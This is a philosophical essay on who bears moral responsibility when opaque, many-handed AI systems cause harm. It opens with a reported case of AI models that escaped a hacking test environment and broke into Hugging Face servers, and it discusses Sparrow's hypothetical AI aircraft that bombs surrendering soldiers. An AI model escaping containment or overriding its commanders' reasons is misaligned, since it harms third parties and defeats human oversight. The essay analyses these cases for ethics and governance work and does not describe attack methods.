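# Moral responsibility for the outcomes of advanced AI: opaque systems and many hands

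## What moral responsibility requires, and what threatens it

OpenAI (2026) disclosed that in July 2026 AI models it was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models they were.

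Moral responsibility is a relation between someone who acts and an outcome, and it justifies praising the person, blaming them or expecting something of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that philosophers have mostly developed the idea using cases in which a human being does something with direct and well-defined consequences. Advanced AI is different because its makers often cannot explain why a system did what it did, and because hundreds of people may have helped build and deploy it. Whether anyone can still be responsible for the result depends on the kind of responsibility in question, and on what a person must be like, and must have done, to bear it.

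### Kinds of responsibility

Suppose a lorry's brakes fail on a hill and the lorry knocks down a cyclist. The driver caused the injury, in the sense that the cyclist would be unhurt had the driver stayed at home. No moral conclusion follows from this alone. If the brakes had passed an inspection the day before and gave no warning, the driver did nothing wrong.

The driver is still answerable, meaning that those affected may rightly demand that the driver account for what happened. The cyclist may ask how fast the lorry was going and whether the driver tried the brakes at the top of the hill. A passenger asleep in the cab owes no such answers. If the driver's answers are entirely satisfactory, the driver was answerable but not to blame.

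Blameworthiness requires fault. A driver who notices that the brake pedal has gone soft, but keeps driving to make a delivery on time, deserves resentment and perhaps punishment. The driver is blameworthy for taking that risk even if the road is empty and no one is hurt.

Liability is a legal duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. If the driver was careless, the haulage firm will in many countries owe the cyclist compensation, even if its managers did everything properly. People often confuse liability with responsibility, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and by considering only who must pay, they overlook the other aspects of responsibility.

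Finally, forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent future harm or put things right, regardless of who was to blame for the past. A fleet manager who joins the firm a week after the crash had no part in it, but must still have the other lorries' brakes checked.

Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, complains that hardly any two commentators on AI use "accountability" in the same way, so they often talk past each other. Some philosophers mean something close to blameworthiness. The political scientist Mark Bovens gave the word a narrower institutional sense, in which one party has an enforceable duty to explain and justify its conduct to another, which may question it, judge it and possibly impose sanctions. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) adopt this sense as part of their own account in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.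 The haulage firm is accountable in this sense to a licensing authority that can inspect its maintenance logs and take away its licence. Such accountability is an ongoing arrangement that can exist before anything has gone wrong. People who are not at fault can also be accountable, since a society may decide that the owner of a dog or a machine must account for what it does.

### The four conditions

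Most of the conditions philosophers place on responsibility are conditions for deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three that most analyses share: a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to choose. The political theorist Thompson (2017) uses two in *Designing Responsibility*: the person's act or omission must be a cause of the outcome, and the person must not have acted in ignorance or under compulsion. Separating the same requirements into four conditions makes it easier to see which ones AI threatens.

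The first condition is agency, the ability to weigh reasons and act on them. Responsibility requires it because blame is addressed to someone who could take it to heart. A corroded brake pipe can contribute to a crash just as a driver can, but nobody resents the pipe, because it cannot weigh reasons. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, makes a similar point about storms. Someone who has lost a home in a storm may look for a person to hold responsible, but all sides in the debate agree that the search is misplaced if everyone took reasonable care beforehand.

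Moral responsibility for an outcome also requires having causally contributed to it. Another driver with equally soft brakes on another road is reckless, but did not hurt this cyclist. Omissions count as well as acts, so a mechanic who skipped the inspection contributed too. By the usual test, a person contributed if the outcome would not have happened without their act or omission. This shows only that the person was one factor among several. Thompson notes that when people single somebody out as *the* cause, they generally rely on a further judgement about what they had a right to expect, which is why a manager's neglect of duty may matter more than what the driver did.

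Under the control condition, a person is responsible only for what they had enough power over, because blaming someone assumes they could have done otherwise. A driver whose brake pedal does nothing could not have stopped. Pressure is a harder case. On Thompson's reading, officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their range of options. A driver whose dispatcher threatens to fire them for being late still has options, though all are unpleasant, and remains responsible for choosing among them.

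Under the knowledge condition, people are responsible only for what they knew, or should have known, they were doing. Somebody who could not have foreseen the harm had no reason to act differently. The condition includes what people should have known because otherwise a driver could be excused by never looking at the warning lamp. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent, and adds that a superior need not have foreseen the particular mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. For example, a manager who sets impossible delivery times can foresee that some driver will skip the brake test, even without knowing which one.

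For Thompson, causal contribution is only a threshold condition, whereas ability to act otherwise comes in degrees, so the driver who half suspected the brakes is less to blame than the one who knew. Not every kind of responsibility needs all four conditions. The law can impose liability on a firm that knew nothing, and the new fleet manager's duty comes from present power and knowledge, without any past contribution. A technology could therefore make blame hard to place even though someone must still explain the harm, pay for it or repair it.

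### Opaque systems and AI agents

A conventional computer program consists of instructions that somebody wrote. In a lorry's warning system, for example, an engineer wrote a rule that turns on a lamp when brake pressure falls below a certain value. If the lamp fails to light when it should, an investigator can look for the faulty line of code.

A neural network, the kind of system behind today's leading AI models, comes about differently. It is a very long calculation made up of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, makes a small adjustment, such as replacing a negative sum with zero, and passes the result on. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and the final layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a set of probabilities for the next word or piece of a word.

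A network's weights start out random, and training software adjusts them without anyone choosing their values. The software runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the wanted one, calculates which way a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*E*/∂*w*, where *E* is the error and η is a small step size. The software repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Engineers heavily shape the network's behaviour by choosing its layout, the examples and the measure of error, but the behaviour itself is encoded in billions of learned numbers, none of which amounts to a rule such as "refuse this request".

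A system is opaque when people cannot tell from its inner workings why it gave a particular output. Opacity differs from secrecy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American judges who used risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the scores were produced, because the algorithm was proprietary. Its owner could have fixed that part of the problem by publishing the algorithm. Publishing a neural network's weights would help much less, because someone who can read every number and repeat the calculation exactly may still be unable to say why the network gave that answer. Opacity is a matter of degree, though, and researchers can sometimes recover part of an explanation.

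An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal through a series of actions. A person sets the goal, and surrounding software passes it to the model with a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished or the system reaches a limit. The person who set the goal does not choose the steps and may never read them. There can be a great many steps. The log of the July intrusion, for example, contained more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

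Engineers call an AI system an autonomous agent because it can carry out complex tasks for long periods without help. Moral philosophers use "autonomy" to mean roughly the capacity to act on thoughts and motives that are authentically one's own. Calling an AI system an agent therefore does not settle whether it meets the agency condition.

### The problem of many hands

The second difficulty comes from the study of government. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) pointed out that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any one official for what a modern state does, because many officials contribute in many different ways. He called this the problem of many hands. He thought moral philosophers had tended to overlook it because they typically imagined an official as a solitary leader who gathers the facts and decides alone.

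Thompson rejected the two usual responses: the hierarchical one, which holds whoever is at the top responsible, and the collective one, which holds the organisation as a whole responsible. He later argued in *Designing Responsibility* that if only the organisation is responsible, then its members are all equally to blame or all excused, whatever each of them did. He defended personal responsibility instead, largely by rejecting bad excuses. One such excuse is that someone else would have done it anyway. If that excuses one official, it also excuses every possible replacement, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. Describing the outcome more narrowly also helps. Perhaps no individual caused "the oil spill", but particular people failed to take the usual precautions in drilling the well.

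This helps a good deal, but Thompson concedes that the harm may still exceed the sum of the individual shares of blame, even when investigators have given everyone their due. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* reports that Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors define the problem as occurring when people can reasonably hold the collective responsible but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible. Better records will help if culprits exist and are merely hard to find, but if no individual meets the conditions for responsibility, a perfect record would only confirm that. Da Silva accordingly separates many hands from the responsibility gap, a harm for which someone ought to be responsible although nobody meets the conditions to the needed degree, and notes that a committee of three can produce such a gap.

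Helen Nissenbaum extended the problem to computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Software is written by teams, often inside large organisations, and assembled from modules that other teams wrote. The standard illustration is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which did not concern safety, and so failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame a single person, since any one failing alone might have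 killed nobody. Still, many of those involved could have acted differently.

Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability, starting from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that blame requires both causation and fault. Cooper and colleagues explain how each barrier works and argue that machine learning raises all four. In their account, the problem of many hands makes it hard to tell who caused a harm. When people treat "bugs" as an inevitable feature of software, they overlook that an error may be somebody's fault. When they blame the computer, they overlook the people who could answer for the harm. The fourth barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies sell a product but disclaim its consequences, and so avoid accountability even when it is clear who is to blame.

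### Which conditions are under attack

Opacity threatens both control and knowledge. A developer, meaning whoever builds a model, cannot correct unwanted behaviour by deleting a line of code. Further training may alter other behaviour as well, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try. The philosophers van de Poel and Sand observe that with new technologies, including AI, people may be unable to learn of some risks before the harm occurs. But a developer who cannot predict a particular output may still know that models of this type produce surprising ones. That knowledge weakens ignorance as an excuse and puts the developer in much the same position as the manager with the impossible delivery times.

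The problem of many hands threatens both causal contribution and agency. Each contribution may be small, replaceable, or harmless without the rest, so the but-for test gives a doubtful answer for everyone. Agency is in doubt because there may be no person who made the decisive choice. One team selects the training data and another decides which tests are sufficient. A deployer, which puts the model to use in a product or organisation, connects it to tools, and a user gives it a task. Each is an agent with respect to their own part, but none of them chose the combination. Attributing that choice to the organisation assumes that an organisation can be an agent, which philosophers dispute.

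The two difficulties also make each other worse. After the lorry crash, an inspector can take the brakes apart, find the corroded pipe, and follow the paperwork to the mechanic who passed it. A neural network seldom has a single faulty part like that. A harmful output depends on a vast number of weights, which several teams shaped together, so even a complete list of who did what may not show whose contribution caused it.

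## The argument that learning machines leave nobody responsible

The debate over who could be responsible for the behaviour of neural networks began long before today's language models existed. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave it its name and its main argument. He began with how people normally divide responsibility for machines. A manufacturer hands control to the operator by describing what its product does in normal use. Somebody who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, since everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have allowed for that.

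Matthias thought that machines which learn as they work upset this arrangement. Suppose the lifts in a tall office building adjust their own settings to the flow of passengers, and one day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which costs the firm a great deal of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run. It could not have predicted this wait, though, or removed the error beforehand, because the lifts learn by trial and error. The argument can be set out like this:

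1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it operates, in response to its surroundings.
3. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can therefore predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Nobody else has more control over it than they do.
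5. So if it causes harm in such a situation, nobody can justly bear responsibility for that harm.

Matthias adds that society will not give up these machines, because simpler programs cannot do the work, and must therefore deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

The claim about learning needs some adjustment for current systems. Developers of language models usually fix the weights before release, so they can at least test the same network that their customers will use. But an AI agent's behavior still depends on the files, web pages and messages it comes across, which nobody can list in advance.

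The argument depends mostly on the control premise. Few people would deny that a neural network can produce outputs its makers did not foresee, but this excuses them only if responsibility requires control over the particular output, and not merely over the risk of outputs like it. Matthias touches on responsibility for risk in two footnotes. In one, he allows that the lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. In the other, he supposes that a manufacturer might know that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance, and he dismisses the figure because it does not guarantee against errors. But control does not ordinarily require a guarantee. A haulage firm that knew three in every hundred of its lorries had bad brakes would hardly be excused because it did not know which ones.

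### Sparrow's argument by elimination

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. In his view, killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He imagines an aircraft directed by an advanced AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this deliberately, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did the same would be charged with a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should be charged when an AI does it.

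He concludes that the programmers are to blame only if they were negligent. If they warned the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took over the responsibility by using it anyway. A machine that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

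The commanding officer is a more promising candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for weapons that are "autonomous" only in being somewhat unpredictable. He rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the weapon's actions without determining them.

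Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either, because that would make sense only if people could punish it, and they could punish it only if it could suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved people as human suffering does. A robot that suffered in this way would be a moral person, and sending it into battle would be no better than sending a soldier. So the programmers and the officer fail the control condition, and the machine fails the agency condition, if agency includes the capacity to suffer. Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who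 takes the blame.

The weakest part of this argument is the case for clearing the officer. Sparrow assumes that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. Yet a nightclub that hires a doorman it knows to be violent shares the blame for his next assault, even though he is a fully autonomous adult. If his autonomy does not clear the nightclub, it is hard to see why the lesser autonomy of a machine should clear the officer who sent it out. Sparrow also limits his conclusion, saying that the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray.

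### What counts as a gap

A responsibility gap requires more than a harm for which nobody is responsible, since earthquakes also cause such harms. Da Silva discusses a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a responsibility gap exists if and only if a merely minimal agent does something, nobody is responsible for it, and a human being who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A merely minimal agent can pursue goals and select actions but cannot bear moral responsibility.

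A flood leaves no gap under this definition because water is not even a minimal agent, so there is no act that a human might have performed in its place. If people neglected a dyke, they are responsible for the flood in the ordinary way. But the definition may still be too wide. A dog that breaks a sound lead and bites a child seems to satisfy all three conditions, yet few people think that dog bites leave a gap in moral responsibility.

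According to Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, a gap exists when it seems fitting to hold people to account for something to a certain degree, but either nobody qualifies or those who do qualify only to a lesser degree. Da Silva develops this account and prefers it because it allows for partial gaps. Suppose the engineers behind Sparrow's aircraft skipped a few tests. They deserve some blame, but much less than a pilot who deliberately killed prisoners, and the difference is the gap.

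The mismatch account depends on a judgement about how much responsibility there ought to be, and that judgement may be wrong. Da Silva therefore requires the intuition to be robust and, plausibly, justified, and the flood victim's wish for a culprit does not meet that requirement. Matthias's own examples show how much the argument depends on this judgement. In one, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, which is how people normally treat accidents. In another, the vehicle learns to choose its own route and falls into a hole, and he counts this as a gap. Nobody had enough control in either case. A defender of the gap has to explain why the vehicle's choosing its own route turns an accident into something for which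 a person ought to be responsible.

A responsibility gap also differs from a case in which someone is responsible but hard to find. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps in chewing gum that a stranger dropped.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, whose classification Da Silva summarises, think there are four gaps. Another of Matthias's cases can illustrate them. In it, a program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers, and it reports cancer in a healthy patient.

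- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the wrong diagnosis.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people involved are less able to make sense of what they and others did, so a nurse who passed on the result cannot explain it.
- In a public accountability gap, people cannot get reasons for a decision from the institution behind it, such as the health authority that adopted the program.
- In an active responsibility gap, people such as the engineers do not understand how their own actions relate to what the technology does.

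Da Silva warns against treating these as a single problem, because a remedy for one may not help with another. If the health authority explained the diagnosis, the patient would know the reasons for it but would still have nobody to blame. Matthias and Sparrow mainly argued that there is a culpability gap.

### Testing the control premise

One reply to Matthias and Sparrow is that earlier control is enough for responsibility. A drunk driver may be unable to steer by the time of the crash, but the driver chose to drink and then to drive. Likewise, somebody chose to build the learning machine and somebody chose to use it. Da Silva places Himmelreich among the philosophers who argue that apparent responsibility gaps disappear when we describe more carefully what people controlled. An officer who sends out an autonomous aircraft does not control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers,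 but does control whether anyone is exposed to the risk of such a bombing. The officer can also foresee that kind of failure without foreseeing the specific instance. Similarly, whoever decided to test OpenAI's models for hacking ability in July 2026 took a risk, whether or not they could have predicted a break-in at Hugging Face.

On this reply, there is nearly always a decision that someone must answer for, and if the risk was unreasonable, someone is also to blame. The reply also weakens Matthias's claim that society cannot do without learning machines, because a general need for cancer diagnosis does not force a particular company to release its program before it is ready.

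Tracing harm back to an earlier decision doesn't show that anyone is to blame if the decision was a good one. Suppose that the cancer program is the only help available in a remote district, that its designers published its error rate, and that they were right to prefer false alarms to missed cancers. Neither the clinic nor the designers then deserve blame when a patient receives a wrong diagnosis. The clinic can still explain all this to the patient, and may even owe compensation, if people can owe something for harm they caused without fault.

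Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, argues that the reply fails for truly autonomous machines. If a manufacturer had any influence over what a robot did, he argues, the robot was not truly autonomous. If the robot was truly autonomous, the causal link between the manufacturer and the robot's actions is broken, and even a morally perfect company would have had no say in them. This seems wrong about causation, since the robot would have harmed nobody if the company had not released it. The argument also has less bearing on present-day AI than it appears to. Champagne says that only autonomy resembling free will produces a gap, and that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. People clearly influence what current systems do through the training, instructions and tools they give them.

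Another approach is to build machines so that people keep the right kind of control. Campaigners and diplomats concerned with autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control", which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Having a human present is not enough, because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack without meaningfully controlling any of them. Sparrow had a similar worry about fighter pilots who make the final decision but rely on an AI to tell them whether an approaching aircraft is a friend or an enemy.

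Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. Sparrow's aircraft fails this test if its commanders regard surrender as a decisive reason not to attack and it attacks anyway to avoid having to guard prisoners. Under the tracing condition, people must always be able to trace what the system did to at least one human involved in its design or operation.

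Tracking lets people be in control without approving each step, much as an employer can rely on a good employee. But it fails when it is most needed. If an aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers by mistake, it did not respond to the relevant facts, so the people behind it lacked meaningful control at that moment. If the system is opaque, they may not know beforehand that it will fail in this way, because they can only infer from tests which reasons it responds to. Tracing ensures that somebody can answer for the system, but that person may have taken every proper precaution. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves warn that it is unfair to hold someone responsible who lacked the relevant control. Their conditions work better as standards for builders and buyers, who may be at fault if they knowingly use a system that does not meet them.

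Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, gives a more concrete rule. He would prohibit weapons with a human "out of the loop", which nobody supervises once they are in action. He thinks some weapons with a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in, may be acceptable under restrictive conditions. This rule gives somebody a chance to prevent the harm, but only if the attack is slow enough for that person to step in.

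These disputes reflect a disagreement about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, distinguish two views. On the first, facts about who is responsible determine whom it is right to blame. On the second, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, practices such as resentment and gratitude make people responsible. They found no author who holds Strawson's view and also believes in responsibility gaps. This is understandable, since anyone who starts from practice can revise the theory when the two conflict. But practices can be mistaken too. Toddlers would not become responsible for their actions just because most people began to blame them, and a blameless officer would not become responsible just because everyone agreed to hold the officer responsible.

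### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that there may be responsibility gaps but see little cause for concern. According to Da Silva, Peter Königs calls them a "philosophical mirage", because harm involving AI generally results from recklessness or malice by developers or users. As Champagne reports, Königs allows that gaps may arise where nobody was careless or malicious, but says that "we need not be too concerned about them". The worry that people will take less care if nobody is responsible for the harm has little force against these gaps, since anyone who takes less care than they should is blameworthy.

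Huzeyfe Demirtas makes the point with an example that Champagne quotes. A soldier who has taken all reasonable precautions shoots an arrow into a war zone, and somebody dies. The soldier is not responsible for the death, and Demirtas sees no reason to judge the case differently if the soldier had used an AI system with equal care.

Champagne objects that an arrow can only go wrong, whereas an autonomous machine can cause harm while working exactly as its makers intended. He prefers a comparison with the cartoon revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are little cowboys who decide for themselves where to go, and he asks whether anyone would issue such guns to the police. Presumably nobody should, because that would be reckless, and if a bullet killed a bystander, people would blame whoever had issued the gun. The example supports tracing responsibility to the decision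 to deploy at least as well as it supports a responsibility gap.

Champagne's main argument against Königs concerns the meaning of words. He argues that responsibility is good, because blaming the right people discourages harm, and that a responsibility gap is the absence of this good. Admitting that there is a gap but denying that it is a problem is therefore like admitting that there has been a calamity but denying that it was bad for anyone. At most, it follows that a gap is bad in one respect, and Da Silva points out that something bad in one respect need not be bad on the whole. He adds that people can also use the term descriptively, for a mismatch between theory and intuition. Champagne also argues that the problem is more urgent than a philosophical puzzle such as the relation between mind and body, because people get hurt when an autonomous robot misbehaves. Königs could agree that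 the injuries matter and still deny that the lack of a culprit makes them worse.

John Danaher goes further and argues that a responsibility gap can be desirable when people face tragic choices. In these, even the right decision does a harm that calls for some response, as when two patients need the same ventilator. Da Silva reports that Danaher sees three options, which are to deny that the choice is tragic, make people choose and bear the burden, or delegate the choice to someone or something else. Danaher thinks that delegating to a machine is sometimes best, even if this leaves nobody responsible. A machine feels no anguish, people find delegation psychologically attractive, and delegating may get them to do what ought to be done. But the argument covers only choices in which someone loses whatever happens, and most AI failures are not like that. Even in the ventilator case, the hospital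 would have to answer for its decision to delegate the choice and for the rule that the machine followed.

One can see a serious problem here without believing in responsibility gaps. If the engineers skipped tests, their managers knew, and the hospital ignored a warning, there are too many responsible people rather than too few, and the difficulty is deciding what to do about all of them.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) considers the concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame, as in the chewing gum case. A control misalignment is a wrong distribution of control, as when a nurse has to sign off a diagnosis that only the software company can change. Investigators can address the first by demanding better records, and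 designers can address the second by moving control to where it belongs. Matthias's recent remarks seem to point in the same direction. The Irish Times' *This philosopher foresaw the biggest problem with AI* (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. But replacing the concept does not refute the original argument, which concerned cases where everyone knows all the facts and still finds nobody who deserves the blame.

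Such cases are possible if blame requires control over the particular harm, or if everyone who took the risk was justified in taking it. Sparrow's aircraft might be an example. If its makers tested it thoroughly and its commander had good reason to trust it, nobody may deserve the blame that a human pilot would have deserved for killing those soldiers. This is a gap in blame for a particular harm. It is much harder to defend the claim that nobody is responsible at all, because somebody decided that the tests were sufficient and somebody ordered the flight. The soldiers' families can demand reasons from both, and anyone whose reasons turn out to be bad can be blamed.

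## What people can know about an opaque system, and when ignorance excuses

When an AI system harms someone, the people behind it may say they could not have known. Whether that excuses them depends partly on why they did not know. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), which covers systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, distinguishes three causes of such ignorance. She calls them all forms of opacity, though only one lies in the system itself.

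### Three sources of opacity

The simplest form of opacity is secrecy, where a company or state withholds something it knows about its system. Users, deployers, regulators and the public then lack knowledge that the developer has. Even specialist evaluators see only what a developer lets them see. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release by sending it tasks and relying on some information from the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. METR based a later assessment of the company on much more internal information, so the earlier limits were a choice.

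Burrell calls the next cause of opacity technical illiteracy. Publishing code or test results does little to help people who cannot read them, including most users and judges, and probably many executives of companies that buy AI systems. Engineers do not have this problem, and an organisation can solve it by training or hiring someone. For a bank or a hospital, this kind of ignorance is therefore largely a choice as well, but patients cannot reasonably be expected to study machine learning.

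The last cause of opacity is the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it becomes useful. Neural networks are opaque to everyone, including their developers. Nobody chooses this opacity, although people do choose to build and sell such systems.

The causes of opacity matter because they excuse different people. Suppose a clinic uses a diagnostic model without knowing that it often misses cancer in young patients. If the developer knew and hid the test results, the clinic may have an excuse, but the developer does not. If the developer published the results and nobody at the clinic could interpret them, the clinic should have found someone who could. Both can plead ignorance only if nobody could have discovered the weakness.

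### When ignorance is somebody's fault

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a button on a wall, believing it is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John made a reasonable mistake, he is not to blame. But if he works at the fitness centre and threw away the operating booklet unread, or if he ignored a warning sign above the button, his ignorance is culpable. Most philosophers think that culpable ignorance excuses only partly or not at all.

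John did not know what he was doing when he pressed the button, so we trace his blame for Mary's injury back to an earlier failure to find out. Holly Smith called such a failure a "benighting act" because it leaves the person in the dark. A developer that cancels a safety test and later says it had no idea of the danger is in much the same position as John with his booklet.

But John may not have realised that he ought to read the booklet either. Rosen (2003), in *Culpability and Ignorance*, defended the principle that someone who acts from ignorance is culpable only if culpable for the ignorance, and he applied it to ignorance of right and wrong as well as ignorance of fact. He and several other philosophers, beginning with Michael Zimmerman in 1997, have used this principle in a regress argument:

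1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. People cannot choose their beliefs at will, so they are to blame for their ignorance only if it resulted from an earlier act or omission for which they are to blame.
3. They are to blame for that earlier act only if they knew it was wrong, or were to blame for not knowing.
4. If they did not know, the same questions arise about this earlier ignorance.
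5. So all blame must start with an act that somebody did while believing that it was, all things considered, wrong.

Philosophers call such acts akratic. Defenders of the argument suspect that ignorant wrongdoing seldom begins with an akratic act. If so, few people are culpably ignorant. Rosen adds that it would be very hard to tell which people are.

Suppose a manager at an AI company cancels a week of safety tests because she sincerely thinks the earlier tests were enough. She thinks so because she did not read her staff's objections, and she did not read them because she thought the objectors were habitual pessimists. She never did anything she believed to be wrong, so the regress argument implies that she is blameless, however many people the model harms.

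The argument may even excuse people who know the facts. In *Explaining Away Epistemic Skepticism*, Björnsson imagines Vera, who knows that a vase might be standing outside a door. She thinks she is entitled to risk damaging it, because a museum that puts fragile objects in such places has only itself to blame. Vera seems blameworthy, since she gives too little weight to the damage she might cause. But by the regress argument she is blameless, unless her mistaken view of her rights goes back to something she knew was wrong. A company that knows its model may hurt people, but is convinced that it is entitled to take the risk, would have the same defence.

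Most philosophers take this result as a sign that a premise is false. Alexander Guerrero denies that people must be sure they are doing wrong to be blameworthy. He argues that someone who recognises that an action may well be wrong can be blameworthy for going ahead, because uncertainty about harming others is a reason for restraint. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, argues that ignorance can be culpable even if the person never acted against their own better judgement. People can be culpable because they could reasonably have been expected to inform themselves and failed to do so through vices such as overconfidence, dismissiveness or a lack of curiosity. This would cover the manager who did not read the objections.

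Neil Levy objects that we cannot reasonably expect arrogant people to correct themselves if they see no reason to. One problem with his view is that it gives the most arrogant people the best excuse. It also has limited application to AI companies, because their managers can hardly avoid hearing from critics that they may be wrong. The manager who dismisses her staff's warnings has at least been told there is something to look into. If that made her wonder whether she was right, Guerrero's weaker requirement is met.

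Robison (2018), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, grants the akrasia requirement for the sake of argument but rejects the sceptical conclusion that judgements of blame are never justified. Companies are a promising place to look for justified judgements of blame because their staff write things down, and an email saying "we both know we shouldn't ship this" is good evidence of akrasia.

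### Vargas's doubts about tracing

Tracing has a further difficulty, even if the regress can be stopped. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini explain in *Truth About Tracing* that tracing works for drunk drivers because everyone knows, or should know, what alcohol does to driving. Vargas (2005) argues in *The Trouble with Tracing* that in many other cases that seem to suit tracing, the person could not have foreseen the result. If he is right, we must give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

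For example, an engineer might get into the habit of skimming technical documents as a student, to save time. Fifteen years later she skims a test report and misses a line about the model giving dangerous medical advice, and her company releases the model. She seems blameworthy. But at nineteen she could not have foreseen that her habit would lead to an AI system giving dangerous advice, and by the time she read the report the habit was automatic.

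Fischer and Tognazzini reply that we should describe the result more generally. The student could foresee that a careless reader would some day miss something important, even if she could not foresee this accident. Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, doubts that describing the result more generally is enough to rescue tracing. This approach has limits, because almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described vaguely enough. The question of how specific foresight must be is therefore central for AI, because its makers can often predict how frequently something will go wrong but not when.

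### Ten failures a day

Suppose a chatbot handles ten million conversations a day, and its maker has measured one serious failure per million conversations. A serious failure might be advice to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. The expected number of failures is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 a day,

or 3,650 a year. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance of a day without any is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000, which is approximately e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000. The maker can expect a clean day about once in sixty years. On roughly 96 days out of a hundred, there will be between four and sixteen failures.

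The maker still cannot predict which conversations will go wrong. So when a patient takes the dangerous dose, "we could not have known" is true in the sense that nobody could have picked out that conversation beforehand, but someone could have known that patients would receive advice of this kind.

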